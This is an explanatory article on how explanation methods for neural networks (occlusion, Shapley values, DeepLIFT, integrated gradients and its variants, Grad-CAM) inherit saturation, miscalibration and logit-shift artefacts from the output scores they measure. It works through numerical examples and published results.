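# When explanation methods inherit flaws from the model output they measure

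## What do explanation methods measure when they change a model or its input?

Explanation methods for neural networks identify which parts of an input, the network or its training data led to a given output. Many of them work by intervention, in which a researcher covers part of a photograph, switches off a group of neurons or deletes a document from the training set. The researcher then runs or retrains the model and compares its *output score*, usually a probability, a logit or a loss, before and after the change. If the score changes a lot, the missing part mattered. The explanation consists of differences between these scores, so a defect in the score can end up in the explanation.

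### From a photograph to a loss

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cat, dog and fox. The pixels pass through layers of arithmetic, each of which hands a list of numbers (its *activations*) to the next. The last layer produces one number per class, the *logits*. Suppose a photograph gets 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit z and divides by the total:

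p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

Here the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its *confidence*. A language model does the same calculation over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its vocabulary instead of the three animals.

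Training a classifier requires a measure of error, normally the *cross-entropy loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The loss is 0.066 if the photograph shows a cat and 4.07 if it shows a fox.

Two other scores come up often. The *logit difference* is the logit of one answer minus that of a chosen rival, here 5 − 2 = 3 for cat over dog. The *log-odds* of a probability p is log(p/(1−p)), which is 2.69 for our cat. When the cat logit rises by 1 and the other logits stay put, the log-odds of cat also rise by exactly 1, however high they already are. The probability can't do that, because it has to stop at one. (Logits have a quirk of their own: adding the same constant to all of them changes no probability.)

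### Attribution, ablation and probing

*Attribution* means giving each input feature, component or training document a share of the responsibility for an output. In the classic example, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which is some evidence that the network relied on the object rather than the scenery around it.

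*Ablation* means removing or neutralising a part. The grey square ablates a patch of the input, but the word more often refers to changes inside the network. For example, a researcher sets one neuron's activation to zero, runs the same photograph again, and measures how far the cat's score falls. Researchers can also ablate training data. In leave-one-out attribution, they delete one training example, retrain the model, and take the change in performance as that example's influence. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the research communities working on features, components and training data use much the same techniques under different names. If so, their methods should also share some of the same problems.

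Unlike the other methods, *probing* changes nothing in the model. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from the network's activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), linear probes recover the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a language model's activations at the full stop. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a probe reads the activations at a line break in a poem and predicts the upcoming rhyming word. This second probe ends in its own softmax and learns by minimising its own cross-entropy loss, so its output score is separate from the model's.

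### Three choices behind a removal

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 existing methods that explain a model by removing input features. They found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, what model behaviour it records, and how it summarizes the results as an explanation.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour recorded | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
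| Occlusion | Fixed value in place of the feature | Prediction | Change when one feature goes |
| LIME, for images | Default values | Prediction | Coefficients of a simple additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Average over values the feature takes in the data | Prediction | Shapley value |
| LossSHAP | Average over values that fit the remaining features | Loss on one prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Average over values the feature takes in the data | Loss over the whole dataset | Change when one feature goes |

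The *Shapley value*, borrowed from game theory, is the average change in the score from adding a feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues combined them in different ways to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

In their notation, u(S) is the recorded behaviour when the model has only the features in the set S. With D for the full set, the simplest summary gives feature i the value

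a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

The choice of output score is part of u. Researchers have argued at length over how to remove a feature, but Covert and colleagues identified only a few earlier works that had explicitly considered which behaviour to record. The choice is easy to miss because most methods record "the prediction", and whether that means a probability or its log-odds can look like an implementation detail.

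The choice of which output to measure matters quite a lot. If covering the cat's whiskers lowers the cat logit from 5 to 3 and leaves the other two logits unchanged, the probability of cat falls by 0.27, from 0.936 to 0.665, and the log-odds fall by 2. The loss rises by 0.34 if the photograph shows a cat. But if the true label is fox, the loss falls by 1.66, and a method based on loss will count the whiskers as harmful. All of these numbers are correct, but probability and log-odds track what pushed the model towards "cat", while loss tracks what made it more or less correct.

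### Saturation

*Saturation* occurs when the output score hardly changes even though the evidence behind it does. A much clearer photograph might give logits of 12, 2 and 1. If covering the whiskers again lowers the cat logit by 2, the cat probability falls from 0.99994 to 0.99954. This drop of 0.0004 is nearly 700 times smaller than before, for the same change in the logit. The log-odds fall by 2 in both photographs.

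Saturation can also happen before the softmax. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs whose output reaches its maximum of 1 when either input is on. When both are on, switching off one changes nothing, so removing inputs one at a time gives each a score of zero, even though switching off both takes the output from 1 to 0. A Shapley value would give each input one half. Measuring a logit instead of a probability would not remove the saturation, because it occurs inside the network.

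### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *Miscalibration* is any departure from this, in either direction. *Overconfidence* is confidence that is too high, as when only 70 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.9 are correct. A model is underconfident if 85 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.7 are correct.

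The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose there are 1,000 predictions in two bins:

- 600 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95, and 510 of them (0.85) are correct: a gap of 0.10.
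- 400 predictions have an average confidence of 0.65, and 280 of them (0.70) are correct: a gap of 0.05.

The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, which the single figure doesn't show.

A model can be saturated without being overconfident, and overconfident without being saturated. The two are easy to confuse because both show up at high probabilities. A model that gives 0.9999 and is right 9,999 times in 10,000 is saturated but perfectly calibrated. One that gives 0.6 and is right 40% of the time is overconfident, but its probability can still change substantially.

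Guo and colleagues found calibration errors of typically 4 to 10 percentage points in the image and text classifiers of their day, mostly from overconfidence. One cause they suggest is that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to one. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some newer image models are instead underconfident on data similar to their training data. One of them, ConvNeXt, had a calibration error of 0.094.

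Language models are well calibrated in some settings but not in others. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found base models (those trained only to predict text) remarkably well calibrated on question answering, at least when they answer directly. The proposed reason is that a model which is 70% confident and 60% accurate could lower its loss by lowering its confidence, so long training should remove the gap. Further training with reinforcement learning, to make the model follow instructions, breaks the calibration, and so does having the model reason step by step before it answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the first effect with multiple-choice questions. From the base model to the instruction-tuned one in its chat format, calibration error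 rose from 0.040 to 0.137 for Qwen3 30B and from 0.103 to 0.245 for Gemma 3 27B, while accuracy went up slightly. On mathematical reasoning, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports errors above 0.3, which grow worse under reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the binning differs and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues count the confidence in all four options, not only the chosen one.

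All of these measurements have to be made over groups, because a single photograph has only one label. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.936 and the animal is a cat, the outcome is consistent with 0.936, but also with 0.5 and 0.99. More data doesn't solve this, because the same photograph almost never appears twice. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, proved a version of this for forecasts of continuous quantities. If a forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same input and sometimes passes a test on finite data, then there is another possible source of data on which it is badly off for almost every input and still passes at least as often. So researchers cannot establish that the probability behind one particular explanation was miscalibrated, but they can establish that a model is overconfident on a group, such as photographs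 with half their pixels blacked out, and then study how this affects explanations built from such photographs.

### Temperature scaling

The standard fix for miscalibration is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the cat photograph's logits become 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and its probabilities become 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. The model is less confident, but its answer is still cat because dividing every logit by the same positive number cannot change which is largest. Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled examples the model did not train on. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network for small images from 16.5% to 1.3%, and Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's from 0.094 to 0.016.

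If the model makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, the best T for temperature scaling is zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) warn in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling can therefore add overconfidence when the set of examples is too small. They also prove that, among methods that recalibrate by a linear transformation of the logits, only temperature scaling never changes the model's predictions.

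### A working test for inheritance

That last property suggests a test for whether an explanation has inherited something from the output score. We can repair or replace only the score, keeping the model's decisions fixed on both the intact input and the altered ones, and then recompute the explanation with the same method. If the explanation changes, some of the original came from the score and not from the decisions.

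The effect can be substantial, as the earlier cat photograph with logits 5, 2 and 1 shows. Covering the ears changes the logits to 5, 4.8 and 0, so the dog logit nearly equals the cat logit. Covering the tail changes them to 5, 4 and 4, so both of the other logits are closer to the cat logit.

| | Drop in probability of cat, T = 1 | Drop in probability of cat, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ears covered | 0.39 | 0.23 |
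| Tail covered | 0.36 | 0.28 |

The model answers "cat" every time at both temperatures, but the more important feature is the ears at T = 1 and the tail at T = 2.

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) recalibrated real classifiers without changing any of their predictions, recomputed the explanations, and found different importance rankings on several datasets. The different rankings show that the explanations depend on the models' scores, but not that the new explanations are better. One can also object that an explanation ought to describe a flawed model as it is.

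A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because some changes of score cannot reorder anything. The log-odds rise whenever the probability rises, so switching from one to the other changes the sizes of the effects of single removals from one photograph but not their order. The order can change once a method averages over many subsets of features, as LIME and Shapley values do, or over many photographs. Similarly, a single temperature divides every logit difference by the same number, so an explanation built on logit differences will pass a test that uses one temperature, however well or badly the model is calibrated. A stricter test has to let the temperature vary with how much of the input is missing.

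## Why do explanations based on probabilities fade where the model is confident?

An explanation based on changes in the probability shrinks when the model becomes more certain, as the clearer cat photograph showed. The derivative of the softmax determines how much it shrinks.

### The softmax derivative

Write S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so that p_c = exp(z_c)/S. A small rise in class c's own logit increases both the numerator and S, and the quotient rule gives

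∂p_c/∂z_c = exp(z_c)/S − exp(z_c)²/S² = p_c(1 − p_c)

A small rise in a rival's logit z_i increases only S:

∂p_c/∂z_i = −exp(z_c)·exp(z_i)/S² = −p_c·p_i

One formula covers both cases:

∂p_c/∂z_i = p_c(δ_ic − p_i)

where δ_ic is 1 if i and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. When p_c approaches one, 1 − p_c and every rival's p_i approach zero, so all of these derivatives vanish together. Between the first cat photograph and the clearer one, the derivative of the cat probability with respect to the cat logit falls from 0.060 to 0.00006.

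With two classes, the probability p of a class depends only on the logit difference d, which equals the log-odds. The derivatives of the three common scores with respect to d are p(1 − p) for the probability, 1 − p for its logarithm, and 1 for the log-odds.

| Probability p | Logit difference d | Sensitivity of p | Sensitivity of log p | Sensitivity of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
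| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.000999 | 0.001 | 1 |

Taking the logarithm of the probability barely reduces saturation when the probability is close to 1. At p = 0.999, the probability and the log-probability have almost identical sensitivities. The logarithm does help when the probability is close to 0. At p = 0.001, the log-probability has a sensitivity of 0.999, while the probability is as insensitive as it was at p = 0.999. The cross-entropy loss uses the same logarithm, so it becomes flat when the model is confidently right but stays sensitive when the model is confidently wrong.

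### Rankings within one input and across inputs

An input feature x_j affects the probability by way of the logits. With two classes the chain rule gives

∂p/∂x_j = p(1 − p) · ∂d/∂x_j

The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every feature of a given input. A *gradient map*, which shows this derivative for each pixel, therefore ranks the pixels in the same order whether the researcher differentiates the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds. If software stretches each map to full brightness before displaying it, all three maps look the same.

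Using probabilities instead of log-odds can change comparisons between inputs, because each input has its own p. Suppose we want to know whether whiskers or ears matter more on average across two photographs. On an ambiguous photograph (p = 0.5), the log-odds gradients are 1 for whiskers and 2 for ears. On a clear one (p = 0.99), they are 5 and 1. The average log-odds gradient is 3 for whiskers and 1.5 for ears, but the average probability gradient is 0.15 for whiskers and 0.25 for ears, so the order flips. The clear photograph contributes little to the probability average, which mostly describes what the model does when it is unsure.

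With more than two classes, the order can change within a single map as well. The derivative becomes a sum over the rivals of c:

∂p_c/∂x_j = p_c · Σ_{i≠c} p_i · ∂(z_c − z_i)/∂x_j

When a feature changes cat's lead over a rival, the effect on cat's probability is proportional to the rival's probability. In the first cat photograph, dog has a probability of 0.047 and fox 0.017. Suppose a small increase in the whisker feature widens cat's lead over dog at a rate of 1 and doesn't change its lead over fox, while the tail feature widens the two leads at rates of 0.8 and 2. The whisker feature then matters more to the logit difference between cat and dog (1 against 0.8), but the tail feature matters more to the probability of cat (0.067 against 0.044). Both rankings are correct, because the probability takes fox into account and the logit difference doesn't. The log-odds of cat against everything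 else rank the features in the same order as the probability does, but the plain cat logit may not, because it also responds to changes that raise every logit equally.

These weights also depend on temperature. A higher temperature spreads probability over more rivals, so at T = 2 covering the tail, which strengthened two rivals, overtook covering the ears, which mainly strengthened one.

### A model with two features

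Derivatives describe very small changes, and removing a feature is usually a large one. Take a model with two classes and two features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

log-odds = 4A + 2B

With neither feature the log-odds are zero and p is 0.5. With both they are 6 and p is 0.9975. Now remove one feature at a time from the full input:

| Score | Drop without A | Drop without B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
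| Log-odds | 4 | 2 | 2:1 |
| Probability | 0.117 | 0.0155 | 7.5:1 |
| Log-probability | 0.124 | 0.0157 | 7.9:1 |

Measuring in probability shrinks both effects, but it shrinks the weaker one by a much larger factor. For a confident model, 1 − p is roughly exp(−d), so removing a feature worth *a* in log-odds lowers the probability by about exp(−d)·(exp(a) − 1), which grows roughly exponentially with *a*. If we made the model more confident by adding a constant to its log-odds, the ratio between the two drops would approach (e⁴ − 1)/(e² − 1), or about 8.4. A removal map drawn in probability will therefore tend to show one dominant feature and many near-zeros, even if the features' contributions in log-odds are fairly even.

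Adding A to the empty input, by contrast, raises the probability by 0.482, and adding B raises it by 0.381, a ratio of only 1.3:1. Whichever feature is added first produces most of the available rise. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives 0.299 for A and 0.198 for B, or 1.5:1. The model gives A twice the weight of B throughout, and log-odds give 2:1 under all three procedures.

The 7.5:1 ratio is correct for a narrow question. The drop of 0.0155 is the right number for checking whether the model would still be nearly certain without B, but it is a mistake to read it as B's share of the evidence.

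### A unit that saturates inside the network

Log-odds work so well here because the model's evidence adds up in log-odds. They can't rescue the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to motivate their method, DeepLIFT, because its evidence disappears before any softmax. A network with the behaviour they describe is

h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

The function max(0, ·) is a *ReLU*, the most common nonlinearity in image networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With both inputs on, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so y = 1. A small change in either input shifts the −1 slightly but leaves the ReLU's output at 0, so both gradients are exactly zero. Removing either input alone also has no effect on y. Gradients and single removals can therefore agree because they share a flaw, so their agreement isn't evidence that either is right.

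DeepLIFT instead compares each unit with its value on a *reference* input, which the user picks as neutral. If the reference has both inputs off, then moving from it to the actual input lowers the number entering the ReLU by 2 (from 1 to −1) and the ReLU's output by 1 (from 1 to 0). DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/2, where ordinary backpropagation would use the slope, 0. Each input receives a contribution of 1/2, and the contributions add up to the change in y.

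The method's scores can still fade if the user applies it to a probability. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with a sigmoid, the two-class form of the softmax, whose logit is x₁ + x₂ and whose reference is zero for both inputs. When x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, x₁ gets a score of 0.5. When both are 100, each gets 0.25. The score of x₁ halves even though its contribution to the logit doubles. They therefore recommend computing contributions to the logit.

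DeepLIFT, however, may give different explanations for two networks that compute exactly the same function but have different internal structures. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) pointed this out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The explanations can differ because ratios of finite changes don't obey the chain rule the way slopes do. Their alternative method uses slopes, but takes them at many points.

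### Integrated gradients

*Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. At each point on the way it takes the gradient of the output F. The attribution of feature j is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_j dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over, typically, 20 to 300 points. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*.

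Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there, so the gradient at the input is zero. Along the path from the baseline to the input, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in output. The method also works on the two-input network from the DeepLIFT paper, where it attributes one half to each input.

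Integrated gradients also corrects the attributions for the model with features A and B, if we let the features vary continuously between 0 and 1. At every point on the path the probability gradients are 4p(1 − p) and 2p(1 − p), so the attributions keep the 2:1 ratio, at 0.332 and 0.166, even though the score is a probability. But completeness requires the attributions to sum to F(x) − F(x′), which can't exceed one when F is a probability. If we add a third feature C worth 6 in log-odds, A's attribution falls from 0.33 to 0.17, although its effect on the log-odds is unchanged. Comparing A's attribution across inputs with different amounts of other evidence is therefore still unsafe. The original paper defines F as a function with values between 0 and 1, so this limitation applies to the method as first described.

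There is also some dispute about what a good attribution looks like. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from different sets of axioms. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, which is a more serious limitation for saturation.

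### The flat part of the path

On real images, the output often stops rising early. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper on the same idea, ran thirty random ImageNet photographs through an Inception network at brightness levels from black to normal. For most of them, the top probability had flattened by α = 0.2. This happened even for photographs whose final probability was well below one, so a softmax output nearing its maximum doesn't fully explain it. The scores before the softmax and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too. A plausible reason is that a photograph at a third of its normal contrast is still easy to recognize, so a network trained to classify photographs under varied lighting would respond little to further increases.

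When the output stays flat over most of the path, that stretch would ideally contribute nothing to the attribution. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this holds for three ImageNet classifiers, using 2,500 validation images and 200 steps per path. They explained the logit of the labelled class, so the softmax was not involved. They split each path where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, computed a separate attribution for each side, and compared their sizes (the square root of the sum of squared pixel attributions).

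| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α at the split | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Size of flat part ÷ size of rising part | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Faithfulness score, full path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness score, rising part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness score, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Instability under small noise, full path | 0.571 | 0.807 | 0.712 |
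| Instability under small noise, rising part only | 0.534 | 0.771 | 0.597 |

The flat part, which accounts for a tenth of the rise, produces an attribution 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the rising part, which accounts for the other nine tenths. This ratio depends somewhat on where the flat part begins. With the split at 99% of the rise, it is still 1.6 for Inception-v3 but drops to about 1.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 for VGG-19. The attributions from the two parts also emphasize different pixels. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.26 and 0.47. On all three networks, the ordinary full-path attribution was more similar to the flat part's attribution than to the rising part's.

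How can a flat output produce large attributions? The slope of the output along the path is

dF/dα = Σ_j (x_j − x′_j) · ∂F/∂x_j

A flat output means that this sum is near zero. The individual terms can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel. Here is a made-up case with four pixels:

| Pixel | Rising part | Flat part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
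| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Completeness holds in every column, but the flat part is 2.2 times as large as the rising part, and the two most prominent pixels in the final map are the ones that contributed nothing while the logit was rising. Miglani and colleagues found that gradients spike where the logit rises, then shrink but stay well above zero over the flat part, which is usually longer.

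In DeepLIFT's example, the gradients themselves vanish, so the explanation fades to nothing. In these image networks, the gradients don't vanish but cancel out when summed along the path, so the explanation fills with noise. Both count as saturation because the output barely changes, but a method that fixes one may not help with the other.

The softmax can even be useful when we explain the probability instead of the logit, because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies the target logit's gradients and suppresses them on a plateau where p is close to one. Miglani and colleagues warn against relying on this suppression, because it depends on the height of the plateau, and the factor is largest at p = 0.5.

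Dropping the flat part improved both measures on all three networks. The faithfulness score rose by 11% to 17%. This score is the area between two curves of model output as pixels are blacked out in steps of 10%, starting from the top of the ranking for one curve and from the bottom for the other. The gain is modest, and it isn't independent evidence, because the score uses the same model's output on damaged images. A conceptual objection is that the rising part explains how the network reaches its answer on a faint version of the photograph. For Inception-v3, it covers on average the path from a blank image to one at 28% of full contrast. The gradients in the flat part are real properties of the network near the actual photograph. They are a poor guide to which pixels produced the answer, but they could, for example, show which small changes would disturb it.

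This kind of saturation isn't universal. In Shrikumar and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, integrated gradients did about as well as multiplying the gradient by the input. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on that data.

### Weighting the path by the output's slope

A cut at 90% is arbitrary, and it treats everything before the cut as equally informative. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, weight each gradient by the slope of the output at that point:

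IDG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_j · dF/dα dα

The weight is zero where the output is flat, so the noise there disappears however large the individual gradients are. The method also places more sampling points where the output rises steeply.

In tests on 5,000 ImageNet images with three classifiers and four scores, the new method beat ordinary integrated gradients, the version cut at 90% and two other path methods in all twelve comparisons. One of the scores, the deletion score, is the average probability of the class as the top-ranked pixels disappear, so lower is better. With ResNet-101, it was 0.181 for integrated gradients, 0.148 for the cut version and 0.108 for the new method. Part of the improvement comes from the sampling. In a separate test on the same network, the insertion score (higher is better) was 0.513 for integrated gradients, 0.546 for the slope-weighted version with evenly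 spaced points, and 0.586 with the points concentrated on the rise.

The theory is weaker than the test results. The method violates completeness and linearity even when the output never falls along the path, although Walker and colleagues state that it keeps these and the other axioms of integrated gradients under that condition. Summed over all features, the attributions equal the integral of (dF/dα)², not F(x) − F(x′). If the logit rises steadily from 0 to 7, they add up to 49. Doubling the output would quadruple them, which violates linearity. A user can still rank the pixels of one image with this method, but the attributions are no longer shares of the output, and comparing their sizes across images is harder to justify than before.

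### Choosing a different path

Another option is to avoid the flat region. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts its path at the photograph and takes repeated small steps that make the network's internal representation more like that of a reference image from another class. The end of the path becomes the baseline. Because each step follows the gradient towards the other class, the prediction falls quickly from the start, and less of the path lies in the flat region. The attributions still satisfy completeness, but relative to a baseline that differs for each photograph.

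IG² performed well, but not on every measure. On ImageNet, the score for adding pixels in order of importance rose from 0.476 with ordinary integrated gradients to 0.656 with IG², and the score for deleting them improved from 0.205 to 0.115. Much of the improvement in the deletion score may come from the baseline rather than the path, since a version of integrated gradients that keeps the straight line but uses real images as baselines scored 0.116. On synthetic data, IG² had the best faithfulness score (0.610), but KernelSHAP came closer to the true Shapley values (0.901 against 0.833). Ordinary integrated gradients also had a better infidelity score than IG² (0.015 against 0.021, where lower is better). DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, did better than IG² on two of the four measures for faults in semiconductor wafers.

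IG² also changes what the map explains. For a photograph of a Doberman, the map shows what separates the Doberman from the chosen reference, so a different reference can give a different map. Zhuo and Ge show this with a handwritten 5, where the highlighted strokes depend on whether the reference is a 3, a 6 or a 9. This is an advantage for many purposes, but it makes scores from different references hard to pool.

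### Second derivatives for language models

For language models, the usual output score is the log-probability of the next token, which the table of sensitivities shows to be nearly flat when the model is sure of the token. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, try to recover the missing influence from the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Their score for an earlier token i is

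M_i · (β·S_i + γ·I_i)

Here M_i measures how much attention flows from token i to the position of the prediction, S_i is the size of the second derivatives for that token, and I_i is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's predictions with and without the token. By default, β and γ are both 0.5.

Second derivatives can help in some flat regions, such as the bottom of a valley, where the gradient is zero but the curvature is not. They don't help when the flatness comes from confidence. With two classes, the first derivative of log p with respect to the logit difference is 1 − p, and the second is −p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 the second derivative is about −0.001, so it has faded as much as the first. Second derivatives also don't help with a ReLU that outputs zero, because they are zero there too.

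The divergence term does involve actually removing a feature, but it is computed from probabilities and inherits their behaviour. In the model with features A and B, removing A gives a divergence of 0.115 and removing B gives 0.011. This ratio of 10.7:1 is further from 2:1 than the ratio for the plain probability was.

Pramanik and colleagues also give an example where integrated gradients returns zero. The function is a ReLU of x₁ + x₂ − 2, with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). Zero seems right, because the output is 0 at both points and everywhere between them, so there is no difference to attribute. Still, the example shows that an input with no effect here might have one elsewhere, and that the choice of baseline matters.

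Their ablations suggest that the Hessian is not the main reason the method works. On GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, the full method scored 9.78 on a faithfulness measure, while the Hessian term alone scored 2.89. In a test of agreement with tokens that two other language models had marked as relevant, the Hessian alone scored 0.68, the divergence alone 0.82, and an equal mixture of the two 0.89. In intervention tests averaged over four models, removing the Hessian did less damage than removing either of the other components. The Hessian adds something, but these results are averages over whole datasets and don't isolate the confident predictions, where a repair is most needed.

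Some of the main results also need caution. One of the paper's measures scales the total attribution to one, then subtracts the attribution on irrelevant text from the attribution on relevant text. A score defined this way can't exceed 1, but the paper reports scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for the new method, so they must come from some other calculation. The method's lead is much smaller on a standard deletion test, where it scores 0.60, compared with 0.59 for its closest competitor and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

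## Does using raw logits solve the problem?

A logit has no ceiling, so an explanation based on one doesn't shrink when the softmax saturates. Early saliency research used logits, but for a different reason. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made pictures of what a network had learned about a class by starting from a blank image and adjusting the pixels to raise the class's logit. They avoided the probability because an optimiser can also raise it by lowering the other classes' logits, and they wanted the images to focus on one class. When they tried the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". The same paper introduced saliency maps based on the gradient of the logit, and most later gradient methods also used the logit.

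However, the decision also depends on the other classes' logits. A model answers "cat" because the cat logit is the highest, which can't be determined from that logit alone.

### Adding the same function to every logit

Adding a constant to all the logits changes no probability. The same is true if the added amount varies with the input. Let g(x) be any function that returns one number for each input x, and add it to every logit z_k(x). The new probability of class c is

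exp(z_c + g) / Σ_k exp(z_k + g) = exp(g)·exp(z_c) / (exp(g)·Σ_k exp(z_k)) = p_c

This holds at every input, so the predictions, the cross-entropy loss and the gradients of both the probability and the loss all stay the same. The gradient of each logit does change:

∇(z_c + g) = ∇z_c + ∇g

Since g can be anything, so can this gradient. If we choose g = −z_c, the logit of class c becomes zero for every input and its saliency map is blank, although the network classifies exactly as before. Removal methods have the same problem, because adding g changes the drop in a logit by the difference between g's values on the intact and altered inputs.

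Suppose the first cat photograph has three features, whiskers (w), ears (e) and sky (s), all equal to 1. The logits are 3w + 2e for cat, w + e for dog and e for fox, which gives 5, 2 and 1 as before. The table compares this network with two altered versions.

| | Original | 4s added to every logit | 3w subtracted from every logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 5, 2, 1 | 9, 6, 5 | 2, −1, −2 |
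| Probability of cat | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Gradient of cat logit (w, e, s) | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Gradient of cat probability (w, e, s) | 0.135, 0.060, 0 | 0.135, 0.060, 0 | 0.135, 0.060, 0 |
| Gradient of cat logit minus dog logit (w, e, s) | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |

In the second network, the sky is the top feature for the cat logit, although no change to the sky can alter any answer. In the third, the whiskers have a gradient of zero, although they matter most to the decision. Each gradient correctly describes its own network's cat logit, but it is a mistake to read it as an explanation of why the network answers "cat".

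### A heatmap that moves to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a shift like this into VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The network's last pooling layer outputs a stack of small grids, called channels, which record where in the image various patterns occur. They added up the top-left activations of all the channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit.

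They then applied *Grad-CAM*, a popular heatmap method. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the output score over that channel's grid, adds up the weighted channels, and keeps only the positive values. On a photograph containing a soccer ball, the altered network's logit-based heatmap moved to the upper left corner. It stayed there when they asked about a different class, "maze", and when they used a photograph of a dog. The altered network's probabilities and probability-based heatmaps were identical to the original's.

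It is slightly surprising that the added term appears in the corner of the map. Grad-CAM averages gradients over all positions, so the textbook formula should spread the term over all the places where the channels are active. A variant that multiplies gradients and activations position by position would put it in the corner. With either formula, the term changes the logit-based map but not the probability-based one.

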